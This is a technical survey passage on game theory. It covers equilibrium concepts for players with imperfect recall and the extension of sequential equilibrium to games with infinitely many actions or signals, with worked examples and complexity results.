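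John Hillas and Dmitriy Kvasov developed a similar commitment-based definition, which is equivalent when there is no absentmindedness. Otherwise, the two definitions can recommend different moves after a player departs from her plan. In one of Halpern and Pass's examples, a player can choose L, which ends the game with a payoff of 2, or R. After R, she can take 1 or go on to a node that she can't tell apart from the first one, where L gives 0 and R gives 1.5. She plans to choose L but finds that she has chosen R. Halpern and Pass treat this as a slip and assume she would choose L next time, so she should take the 1. Hillas and Kvasov assume that she is following a plan to choose R, so she should go on for 1.5.

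In *Sequential Equilibrium in Computational Games*, players can choose what to forget. Each player picks a program to play the game and loses utility for the resources it uses, such as memory. The program's internal states determine the player's information sets, so switching programs changes what the player will remember. Under natural assumptions about these utility losses, the ex ante and interim versions then coincide. But penalising computation can leave a game with no equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors with a small penalty for randomising, a player who randomises can always do better by making a fixed choice, and no pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium.

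### A separate decision maker at each information set

The multiselves approach treats a player's information sets as separate decision makers, as Selten's agent normal form does. Each takes the player's behaviour at the other sets as given. When the player is absentminded, the approach also needs a rule for how to treat other visits to the same set. Tewolde and colleagues study two versions, each based on a different theory of rational choice.

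Causal decision theory evaluates a choice only by its effects. The driver's choice at this exit doesn't cause his choice at the other, so he considers changing his probability of exiting only here. Evidential decision theory also takes into account what a choice is evidence of. Exiting with a new probability here is evidence that he does the same at the other exit, so he considers changing the probability at both.

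Each theory has a matching rule for beliefs, as Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) explain in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*. The rules take their names from the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a researcher puts Beauty to sleep and tosses a fair coin. After heads, he wakes her on Monday only. After tails, he wakes her on Monday, erases her memory of it, and wakes her again on Tuesday. "Thirders" hold that on waking she should give heads a probability of 1/3, because a third of all awakenings follow heads. "Halfers" say 1/2, because she has learned nothing new.

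Causal decision theory is paired with generalised thirding, under which beliefs are proportional to the expected number of visits. The driver then assigns probability 3/5 to being at the first exit and 2/5 to being at the second. Evidential decision theory is paired with generalised double halving, which keeps the original probability of each complete course of play and divides it equally among the visits in that course. The driver leaves at the first exit with probability 1/3 and passes it with probability 2/3, and the rule splits this 2/3 equally between the two exits. He therefore assigns probability 2/3 to being at the first exit, and his expected payoff is 4/3, as it was in the bar.

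With either pair, exiting with probability 1/3 is the only equilibrium. Piccione and Rubinstein's calculation in favour of 2/3 mixes the two approaches, because it counts visits but also applies the new plan at the next exit.

### How the two versions relate to Nash equilibrium

Every Nash equilibrium is an evidential equilibrium, and every evidential equilibrium is a causal one. In a Nash equilibrium, no other plan gives a player a higher payoff. An evidential equilibrium only rules out better plans that differ at a single information set. A causal equilibrium only requires that the payoff not rise as the player begins to shift probability towards another action at one set. A plan that is the best available at a set meets this condition, because otherwise a small shift would raise the payoff.

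If no course of play visits an information set twice, the payoff is linear in the probabilities of the moves at that set. The slope then gives the full effect of any change in those probabilities, so the causal and evidential equilibria are the same.

Causal and evidential equilibria can differ when a player may visit the same information set more than once. Suppose a driver gets 6 for taking the third of three exits and 0 otherwise. If he plans to exit at every opportunity, he gets 0. Under causal decision theory, he can't gain by continuing once, since he expects to leave at the next exit for 0. Under evidential decision theory, he can consider continuing with probability 1/2 at every exit, which would give him 6 × 1/8 = 0.75. The plan is therefore a causal equilibrium but not an evidential one.

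Neither version ensures that a player coordinates with herself. Suppose a player chooses left or right, forgets her choice, and chooses again. She gets 2 for right twice, 1 for left twice and 0 otherwise. Choosing left twice satisfies both versions, because changing either choice alone would lower her payoff from 1 to 0. It would still be an equilibrium however much she got for right twice, so there is no limit to how much worse it can be than the best plan. If she could remember her first choice, she would match it, so she would start with right.

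Conitzer (2015), in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, shows that such failures need not come from wrong beliefs. Beauty wakes on three days and each time presses Left or Right, without remembering the other days. She gets $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she does so once, nothing if she does so twice, and $100 if she does so three times. Suppose she is sure that her choices on the other two days match each other. Then pressing Right today earns her $100 more than pressing Left, whether she presses Left or Right on the other days. She therefore presses Right every day and ends up with $100 instead of the $200 she would get by always pressing Left. No one disputes her beliefs about which day it is, which are 1/3 for each. Conitzer also proves that if each day's choice adds separately to the total, a thirder who follows causal decision theory always maximises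 her expected payoff, whereas a halfer who follows it sometimes does not.

These equilibria also require less than sequential rationality does at information sets that play never reaches. Tewolde and colleagues measure each gain from the start of the game, so any action is allowed at those sets. Nicolas Lambert, Adrian Marple and Yoav Shoham extended the causal version to unreached sets and proved that such an equilibrium always exists.

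### Games with no equilibrium

Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018) note that when players can forget, a finite game may have no equilibrium in behaviour strategies.

A penalty shoot-out described by Tewolde and colleagues has no Nash equilibrium in behaviour strategies. The shooter picks a side before the whistle and again just before kicking, when she has forgotten her first choice. She gets a proper shot only if the two choices match, and then scores if the goalkeeper jumps the other way. In a Nash equilibrium neither player could favour a side, because the other would exploit it. But if the shooter picks each side half the time at both decisions, her choices often clash. Choosing left both times would raise her expected payoff from 0 to 1. The goalkeeper would then always jump left. An equilibrium would exist if the shooter could toss one coin and remember the result, but that would require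 some memory.

Randomising evenly throughout is still a multiselves equilibrium, since the shooter can't do better by changing just one of their two choices. Causal equilibria always exist, but evidential equilibria are guaranteed to exist only in games with one player.

These differences affect how hard the equilibria are to compute. The table gives results for solutions within a small error, including earlier ones that Tewolde and colleagues collect alongside their own.

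| Concept | One player | Several players |
|---|---|---|
| Nash (the best plan, if there is one player) | Deciding whether a plan can reach a given payoff is NP-complete | Deciding whether an equilibrium exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Evidential | Finding one is PLS-complete if the number of actions per information set is bounded | Deciding whether an equilibrium exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Causal | Finding one is CLS-complete | Finding one is PPAD-complete |

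Computer scientists believe that Σ₂ᵖ is harder than NP. Problems in PLS always have a solution because step-by-step improvement must eventually stop. CLS is the set of problems in both PLS and PPAD. Finding a causal equilibrium is therefore no harder than finding a Nash equilibrium in a game with perfect recall. Tewolde and colleagues ask whether this makes causal reasoning more suitable for agents with limited computing power.

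The hardness doesn't depend on chance moves, because forgetting can replace them. Suppose a player makes two choices in a row at one information set and gets nothing unless they differ. He will randomise evenly, so "left, then right" and "right, then left" are equally likely and can replace a fair coin toss.

Counterfactual regret minimisation doesn't carry over in general either. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) points out that the idea of a player acting so as to reach an information set becomes unclear if the player may reach it several times. Poker programs do use a restricted kind of forgetting, dropping less important details of earlier betting and cards to save memory.

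### When forgetting helps

With perfect recall the driver would get 4, three times as much as he can expect without it. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde and colleagues, 2024) calls this ratio the value of recall, and shows that in games with several players better memory can hurt everyone. In its example, Alice can keep a small sum or entrust it to an investment program after a free trial. If the program cheats during the trial, the game ends and she gets compensation. If it cheats later, it keeps her money. A program that can't tell whether the trial is over does best to cooperate both times, so Alice trusts it and both gain. With perfect recall, the program would cooperate in the trial and cheat afterwards, so Alice would not invest.

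Forgetting can also give a player bargaining power. In *Bargaining with Absentmindedness*, Wittbrodt (2026) studies a proposer who makes one of two offers in each period until a deadline, and a respondent who accepts or rejects it. Both get nothing if there is no deal. The proposer prefers offer P and the respondent prefers offer R. If the respondent knows the date, he accepts anything in the last period, so by backward induction the proposer offers P at the start and the respondent accepts.

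Now suppose the respondent can't tell which period it is. The game has two periods, waiting doesn't reduce payoffs, and each player gets 2 from their preferred offer and 1 from the other. Besides the equilibrium with immediate agreement on P, the game has two kinds of equilibrium that full recall would not allow.

In one equilibrium, the proposer always offers R. If she offered P, the respondent would believe it was still the first period and reject the offer, hoping to get R. An offer of P is off the equilibrium path, so the strategies don't contradict his belief.

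In the other, the proposer offers P in the first period and, if the respondent rejects it, offers P or R with equal probability in the second. The respondent always accepts R and accepts P with probability 1/2. When he hears P, he believes it is the first period with probability 4/5, because he hears P in the first period of every game and in the second period of a quarter of games. Accepting gives him 1. Rejecting gives him an average of 5/4 in the first period and 0 in the second, so its expected payoff is also 4/5 × 5/4 = 1. One game in eight ends without a deal. On average the respondent gets 9/8, more than the 1 he would get with perfect recall, and the proposer gets 3/2 instead of 2.

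Wittbrodt holds the respondent's other choices fixed, as Aumann, Hart and Perry do. He proves that the equilibria are the same as if the respondent had committed beforehand to accepting P with the same probability in every period. The respondent therefore doesn't have to be forgetful and could instead be a negotiating committee whose mandate sets which offers it may accept and doesn't change as the deadline approaches.

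Delay can occur in this model but doesn't have to, and it depends on the proposer having only two offers to choose from. If she can divide a sum of money in any proportion and her strategy ignores past offers, she can always make a slightly smaller concession slightly earlier. If waiting has any cost, she therefore offers nothing, and the respondent accepts at once.

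## Does the idea extend to infinitely many actions or signals?

Sequential equilibrium is defined only for finite games, but in many economic models a firm can choose any price, and private information such as a cost may be any number in an interval. Players can still have best responses at information sets in these games. However, their beliefs can't be derived from Bayes' rule and small mistakes in the usual way, and some of these games have no equilibrium.

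### When every signal has probability zero

Myerson and Reny (2020), in *Perfect Conditional ε-Equilibria of Multi-Stage Games*, give an example in which chance draws a number uniformly between 0 and 1. Player 1 chooses *x*, which can be −1 or any number from 0 to 1. His payoff is −*x*, so −1 is best for him whatever else happens. If he chooses −1, Player 2 sees chance's number. Otherwise she sees *x*. She then answers −1 or 1 without knowing whether her number came from chance or from Player 1. Her payoff is her answer times (*x* + 1/2), so she should answer −1 if Player 1 chose −1, and 1 if he chose anything else.

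In the only sensible outcome, both players choose −1. Each number Player 2 could see, such as 0.37, has probability zero even when nobody deviates. All her information sets are therefore off the path in the usual sense, although play always reaches one of them.

Taken literally, weak sequential equilibrium would then allow her any belief at every number. She could always believe that Player 1 had deviated and always answer 1. This would give her −1/2 instead of 1/2, so the profile would not even be a Nash equilibrium.

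The usual solution is to calculate beliefs from probability densities, which measure how concentrated probability is near each number. Since Player 1 never deviates, Player 2 can infer from the densities that her number came from chance. But this method may leave beliefs undetermined for a set of signals with total probability zero, and a deviating player may be able to produce exactly those signals.

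### Why small mistakes don't carry over

No probability distribution can give positive probability to every number in an interval. At most ten numbers can have a probability of 1/10 or more, at most a hundred can have 1/100 or more, and so on. One can therefore list all the numbers with positive probability, but no list, even an infinite one, contains every number in an interval. A player who can choose any price in an interval therefore has no fully mixed strategy.

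An analyst could use a different mistake to test each information set. To test Player 2's answer at 0.37, suppose that Player 1 chooses 0.37 by mistake with a small probability ε. If chance drew from only 1,000 equally likely numbers, including 0.37, she would give this mistake the probability

ε / (ε + (1 − ε)/1,000),

which is 91% when ε is 1/100 but only 0.1% when ε is one in a million. It goes to zero as mistakes become rarer. With a continuum of numbers, chance draws 0.37 with probability zero, so the second term disappears and she is certain of the mistake however small ε is. The same argument applies at every number, so she would always have to answer 1, and no equilibrium would pass.

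Another approach requires only that mistakes reach every small interval of actions. Myerson and Reny show that this can miss exact matches that matter. In their example, chance draws a number, Player 1 sees it and picks a number, and Player 2 sees both and picks a third. Both players get 1 if all three numbers are equal and 0 otherwise. Subgame perfection requires both players to match chance's number. But if both pick at random, Player 1 matches chance with probability zero, so the test doesn't restrict what Player 2 would do after a match, and it accepts an outcome in which both players get 0.

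A third approach is to replace the interval with a fine grid, find a sequential equilibrium, and then make the grid finer. This can create information that the original game doesn't contain. In another of Myerson and Reny's examples, chance picks 1 with probability 1/4 or 2 with probability 3/4. Player 1, who doesn't see this, picks *x* from 0 to 1. Player 2 sees *x* if chance picked 1 and *x*² if it picked 2, and tries to guess which number chance picked. Player 1 gets a payoff of 1 if player 2 guesses 1.

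On the grid 0, 0.1, …, 1, Player 1 can choose 0.9. If Player 2 sees 0.9, she knows that chance picked 1, because 0.9 is not the square of any number on the grid. Player 1 therefore gets 1/4 on every such grid. In the original game, he could choose √0.9 ≈ 0.949, and she would see 0.9 if chance picked 2, so seeing 0.9 doesn't prove that chance picked 1. His payoff in every Nash equilibrium of that game is 0.

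*A general definition of perfect equilibrium* (Flesch, Kops and colleagues, 2025) covers games in which everyone moves once and simultaneously. It uses a family of mistakes instead of a single sequence. No member of the family covers every mistake, but any given type of mistake appears in all members from some point on. With finitely many actions, the definition agrees with Selten's perfect equilibrium.

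### Subgame perfection can fail without hidden information

Robson, Harris and Reny found a simple game with no subgame-perfect equilibrium (*The Existence of Subgame-Perfect Equilibrium in Continuous Games with Almost Perfect Information*, 1995). Myerson and Reny set out a four-player version (*Sequential Equilibrium in Multi-Stage Games with Infinite Sets of Types and Actions*, 2015). Player 1 chooses a number *a* from −1 to 1 while Player 2 chooses L or R. Players 3 and 4 see both choices, then each choose L or R simultaneously.

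- Players 3 and 4 each get *a* from R and −*a* from L.
- Player 2 wants to match Player 3. She gets 1 if both choose L and 2 if both choose R, and she loses the same amount if she chose that side and he did not.
- Player 1 loses 10 if Players 3 and 4 choose differently. He gains |*a*| if Players 2 and 3 choose differently and loses |*a*| if they match. He also loses *a*² in every case.

Players 3 and 4 choose R if *a* is positive and L if it is negative. If Player 2 were more likely to choose L, Player 1 would pick a positive *a*, Player 3 would choose R, and Player 2 would do better with R. By the reverse argument, Player 2 can't be more likely to choose R either, so she must choose each with probability 1/2.

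Player 1 then loses exactly *a*² by choosing any *a* other than 0, so he wants to be as close to 0 as possible. But if *a* is always 0, Player 2 is willing to randomise only if Player 3 does too, and Player 4 can't always match a random choice he doesn't see. Player 1 would avoid the risk of losing 10 by choosing a tiny nonzero number instead, and there is no smallest one.

The game does have approximate equilibria. Player 1 can choose 0.01 or −0.01 with equal probability, which lets Players 3 and 4 coordinate on the sign. This lowers his payoff by 0.0001, and he could gain no more than that by deviating. As his two numbers approach 0, Players 3 and 4 still make the same random choice, but in the limit there is no sign for them to coordinate on. Myerson and Reny call this strategic entanglement.

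Robson and colleagues restore the existence of equilibrium in this game and a large class of others by letting everyone see a random public signal, such as a coin toss, between stages. Harris (1990) had already given a related example in *The Existence of Subgame-Perfect Equilibrium in Games with Simultaneous Moves*. Two referees use the random result of a greyhound race to agree on a winner, but can no longer do so once the race always ends in a tie.

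Even with perfect information, a subgame perfect equilibrium may not exist if chance moves. *Dynamic games with (almost) perfect information* (He and Sun, 2020) adapts an example by Erzo Luttmer and Thomas Mariotti. Player 1 picks *a* and then Player 2 picks *b*, each between 0 and 1. Chance draws *x* uniformly between −(2 − *a* − *b*) and 2 − *a* − *b*. Two later players make choices that give Players 1 and 2 payoffs of 2*a* and *b* if *x* is negative, and *a* and 2*b* if it is positive. On average, Players 1 and 2 get 1.5*a* and 1.5*b*, so each wants to choose a high number.

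If both choose 1, however, *x* is always 0, so the later players are indifferent. If their equilibrium choice gives Player 2 less than 1.5, she has no best reply to *a* = 1, because she could always do better by choosing a *b* slightly closer to 1. If it gives her at least 1.5, it gives Player 1 only 1. Player 1 then prefers an *a* just below 1, but no such *a* is best.

He and Sun prove that a subgame-perfect equilibrium exists in games with continuous payoffs if chance never gives any single outcome positive probability. The chance draws can then serve as the public signal. Barelli and Duggan's *Subgame-perfect equilibrium in games with almost perfect information* (2021) shows that adding a public signal to such games creates no new equilibrium payoffs.

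### When information jumps

Hidden moves create further problems, which *Sequential Equilibria in a Class of Infinite Extensive Form Games* traces to information that changes abruptly when an action changes only slightly. In its first example, Ann picks a number *a* from 0 to 1 while Bob picks 0 or 1. Ann sees the product of the two numbers and then guesses Bob's number. She loses *a*, plus another 1 if her guess is wrong, in which case Bob gets 1.

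Ann learns what Bob chose if she pays any positive amount *a*, however small, but she learns nothing if *a* = 0. No positive *a* can be optimal, because paying half as much would reveal the same information. If she always chose 0, Bob could make her wrong half the time, and she would do better to pay a tiny amount. The game therefore has no Nash equilibrium.

Sequential rationality can also be impossible even when a Nash equilibrium exists. In a signalling game from the same paper, based on work by van Damme and Alejandro Manelli, Ann's type *t* is −1 or 1 with equal probability. She picks any number *a* from −1 to 1, and Bob sees *a* and picks *b*, either −1 or 1. Bob gets *a* × *b*, and Ann gets −|*t* − *b* + *a*|.

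Bob's best response is to match the sign of *a*, whatever he believes about Ann's type. Type 1 therefore wants *a* positive but as small as possible, and type −1 wants it negative but as close to 0 as possible. Each type can get the best payoff, 0, only by choosing *a* = 0, but there type 1 needs Bob to answer 1 and type −1 needs him to answer −1. He can't do both, so at least one type has no best choice.

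A Nash equilibrium does exist. Type 1 picks 1, type −1 picks −1, and Bob matches them but tosses a coin after any number in between. Each type gets −1 and can't do better against this plan. Bob would not want to carry out the threat of a coin toss, since he would get |*a*| by matching the sign and only 0 on average from the coin. The game has no proper subgame, so this equilibrium is subgame perfect. Requiring a best response at every information set removes the threat and leaves no equilibrium.

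Infinitely many signals can cause problems even when each player has only two actions. In a game by Ziv Hellman, which Myerson and Reny's 2015 paper describes, one player's number is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the other's is twice that number, minus 1 if the result is 1 or more. Neither knows whose number was drawn first. Each wants to match or mismatch the other's action, depending on their own number. If ε is small enough, no strategies with well-defined probabilities bring both players within ε of their best payoff for almost every number they could receive.

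### Approximate best responses at sets of signals

Myerson and Reny's 2020 concept avoids conditioning on single signals with probability zero. It has three parts:

1. A strategy profile is a conditional ε-equilibrium if, for every set of signals that a player receives with positive probability, changing the player's remaining plan can't raise the expected payoff, given that the signal is in that set, by more than ε.
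2. To test behaviour off the path, the players and chance make mistakes. For example, for any finite list of actions, a player could follow the intended strategy with probability 1 − 1/*n* and otherwise pick from the list. No list contains every action, but any given action is on every list that is long enough. Chance's mistakes similarly need to cover almost every outcome.
3. A profile is a perfect conditional ε-equilibrium if it is the limit of a family of this kind in which every member is a conditional ε-equilibrium.

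The first example shows why chance has to make mistakes. Suppose chance picks 0.37 by mistake with probability 1/*n*, and Player 1 does so with probability 1/*n*². When Player 2 sees 0.37, she thinks the probability that Player 1 deviated is about 1/*n*, so she answers −1.

In finite games where every chance outcome has positive probability, a strategy profile meets the definition for every ε exactly when it is the profile of a sequential equilibrium. In infinite games, each perfect conditional ε-equilibrium is also subgame perfect to within ε, except on a set of histories that has probability zero whatever strategies the players use. Myerson and Reny prove that a perfect conditional ε-equilibrium exists for every ε in a class of games that includes many signalling games. These games have finitely many stages, compact action sets and continuous payoffs. Each signal is a list of exact past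 actions and chance outcomes, and chance's probabilities satisfy a continuity condition.

Allowing an error of ε avoids the problem of a player who wants the smallest positive number. But the strategy profiles may have no limit as ε goes to zero, so Myerson and Reny take limits of the probabilities of outcomes instead. In the four-player game, the limiting probability that *a* is positive is 1/2, but the limiting probability that *a* is above any given positive number is zero. If the positive numbers are split into those above 1/2, those from 1/3 to 1/2, and so on, each piece has probability zero, but together they have probability 1/2. This can't happen in ordinary probability theory. When payoffs are continuous, though, an ordinary distribution usually gives the same expected values.

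Allowing mistakes in chance's moves can also support strange behaviour. Suppose chance draws two independent numbers uniformly between −1 and 3. Player 1 sees the first number and chooses −1 or 1. Player 2 sees his choice but neither number, and she also chooses −1 or 1. He gets the product of their choices, and she gets her choice times the second number. The second number averages 1, so she should always choose 1, and he should then do the same.

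In one perfect conditional ε-equilibrium, however, Player 1 chooses −1 unless the first number is exactly −1, and Player 2 chooses the opposite of his choice. If he chooses 1, she concludes that the first number was −1. She then expects the second number to be −1 as well, because chance's mistake can make both numbers −1 together. Myerson and Reny rule out this equilibrium by letting an analyst restrict chance's mistakes, for example by requiring them to be independent and to move each number only slightly. The analyst then has to add this restriction to the description of the game.

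### Games with noisy information

*Sequential Equilibria in a Class of Infinite Extensive Form Games* (April 2026) instead restricts which games it covers. Players must observe earlier choices with noise, so that the probability density of each signal changes continuously with past actions. In Ann's first game, the information she gets about Bob's choice would then shrink smoothly toward nothing as *a* approached 0. The assumption builds on work by Fabbri and Moroni, who found that any amount of independent noise in what players observe about others' information ensures that an equilibrium exists in many games.

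The definition tests behaviour only at sets of information sets that some strategies can reach with positive probability and that allow slight changes in the player's own past actions. If every player's strategy gives positive probability to every small interval of actions, play reaches all such sets with positive probability. A sequential equilibrium is the limit of a sequence of strategy profiles that each reach all these sets. For any ε > 0, the players' remaining plans must eventually be within ε of optimal at each set.

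Such an equilibrium always exists when action sets are compact and vary continuously and payoffs are bounded and continuous, even if the game never ends. It consists of actual strategies with ordinary probabilities. In finite games, the definition selects the same strategies as Kreps and Wilson's, except that it doesn't specify what players do after departing from their own plans.

The drawback is that the class excludes games in which a player sees exactly which action another chose from a continuum. Each action would need its own set of signals with positive probability, and a continuum has too many actions for that. Ordinary signalling games with a continuum of messages are therefore excluded.

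The paper's main application is a market where one firm chooses its output before another. Suppose the price is 1 minus total output and there are no costs. If both firms choose at once, each produces 1/3 and earns 1/9. If the second firm sees the first firm's output exactly, the first produces 1/2, the second replies with 1/4, and the first earns 1/8.

Suppose instead that the second firm sees the first firm's output with a small, continuous error. Giovanni Maggi showed that in every Nash equilibrium where neither firm randomises, the firms produce as if they had chosen simultaneously. If the second firm expects a fixed output, it treats slightly different signals as noise, so the first firm can't influence it by producing a little more. The second firm may even plan to ignore a signal that proves the first firm produced much more than expected.

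Sequential equilibrium rules out this plan. If the error is at most 0.001, a second firm that sees 0.5 must believe the first produced about 0.5, so it must produce about 0.25. The first firm can therefore secure almost 1/8 in every sequential equilibrium. By Maggi's result, it can earn that much only if at least one firm randomises.

### What updating rules can and can't do

Perfect Bayesian equilibrium doesn't need mistakes, so it seems easier to extend. But Watson notes that several versions, including Bonanno's and the one by González-Díaz and Meléndez-Jiménez, aren't defined for infinite games. His own plain consistency, which updates independent parts of a belief separately, extends to these games with only technical conditions, so it covers a sender who chooses from infinitely many experiments.

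However, Watson proves that plain consistency implies subgame perfection only for finite games, and he doesn't guarantee that an equilibrium exists. He gives an existence argument for signalling games with finitely many types. It assumes, among other things, that one belief about the types is the worst for every type of sender, whatever the sender does, and that each type has a best action against that belief.

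*Perfect regular equilibrium* (2018) replaces Bayes' rule with regular conditional probability, the general version that works with densities. It covers games with several periods and observed actions, in which types and strategies may come from a continuum. Its equilibria are always subgame perfect, and they exist under certain conditions. Some condition is necessary because, in the signalling game between Ann and Bob, Bob's best response never depends on his belief, so no rule for choosing beliefs can produce an equilibrium.
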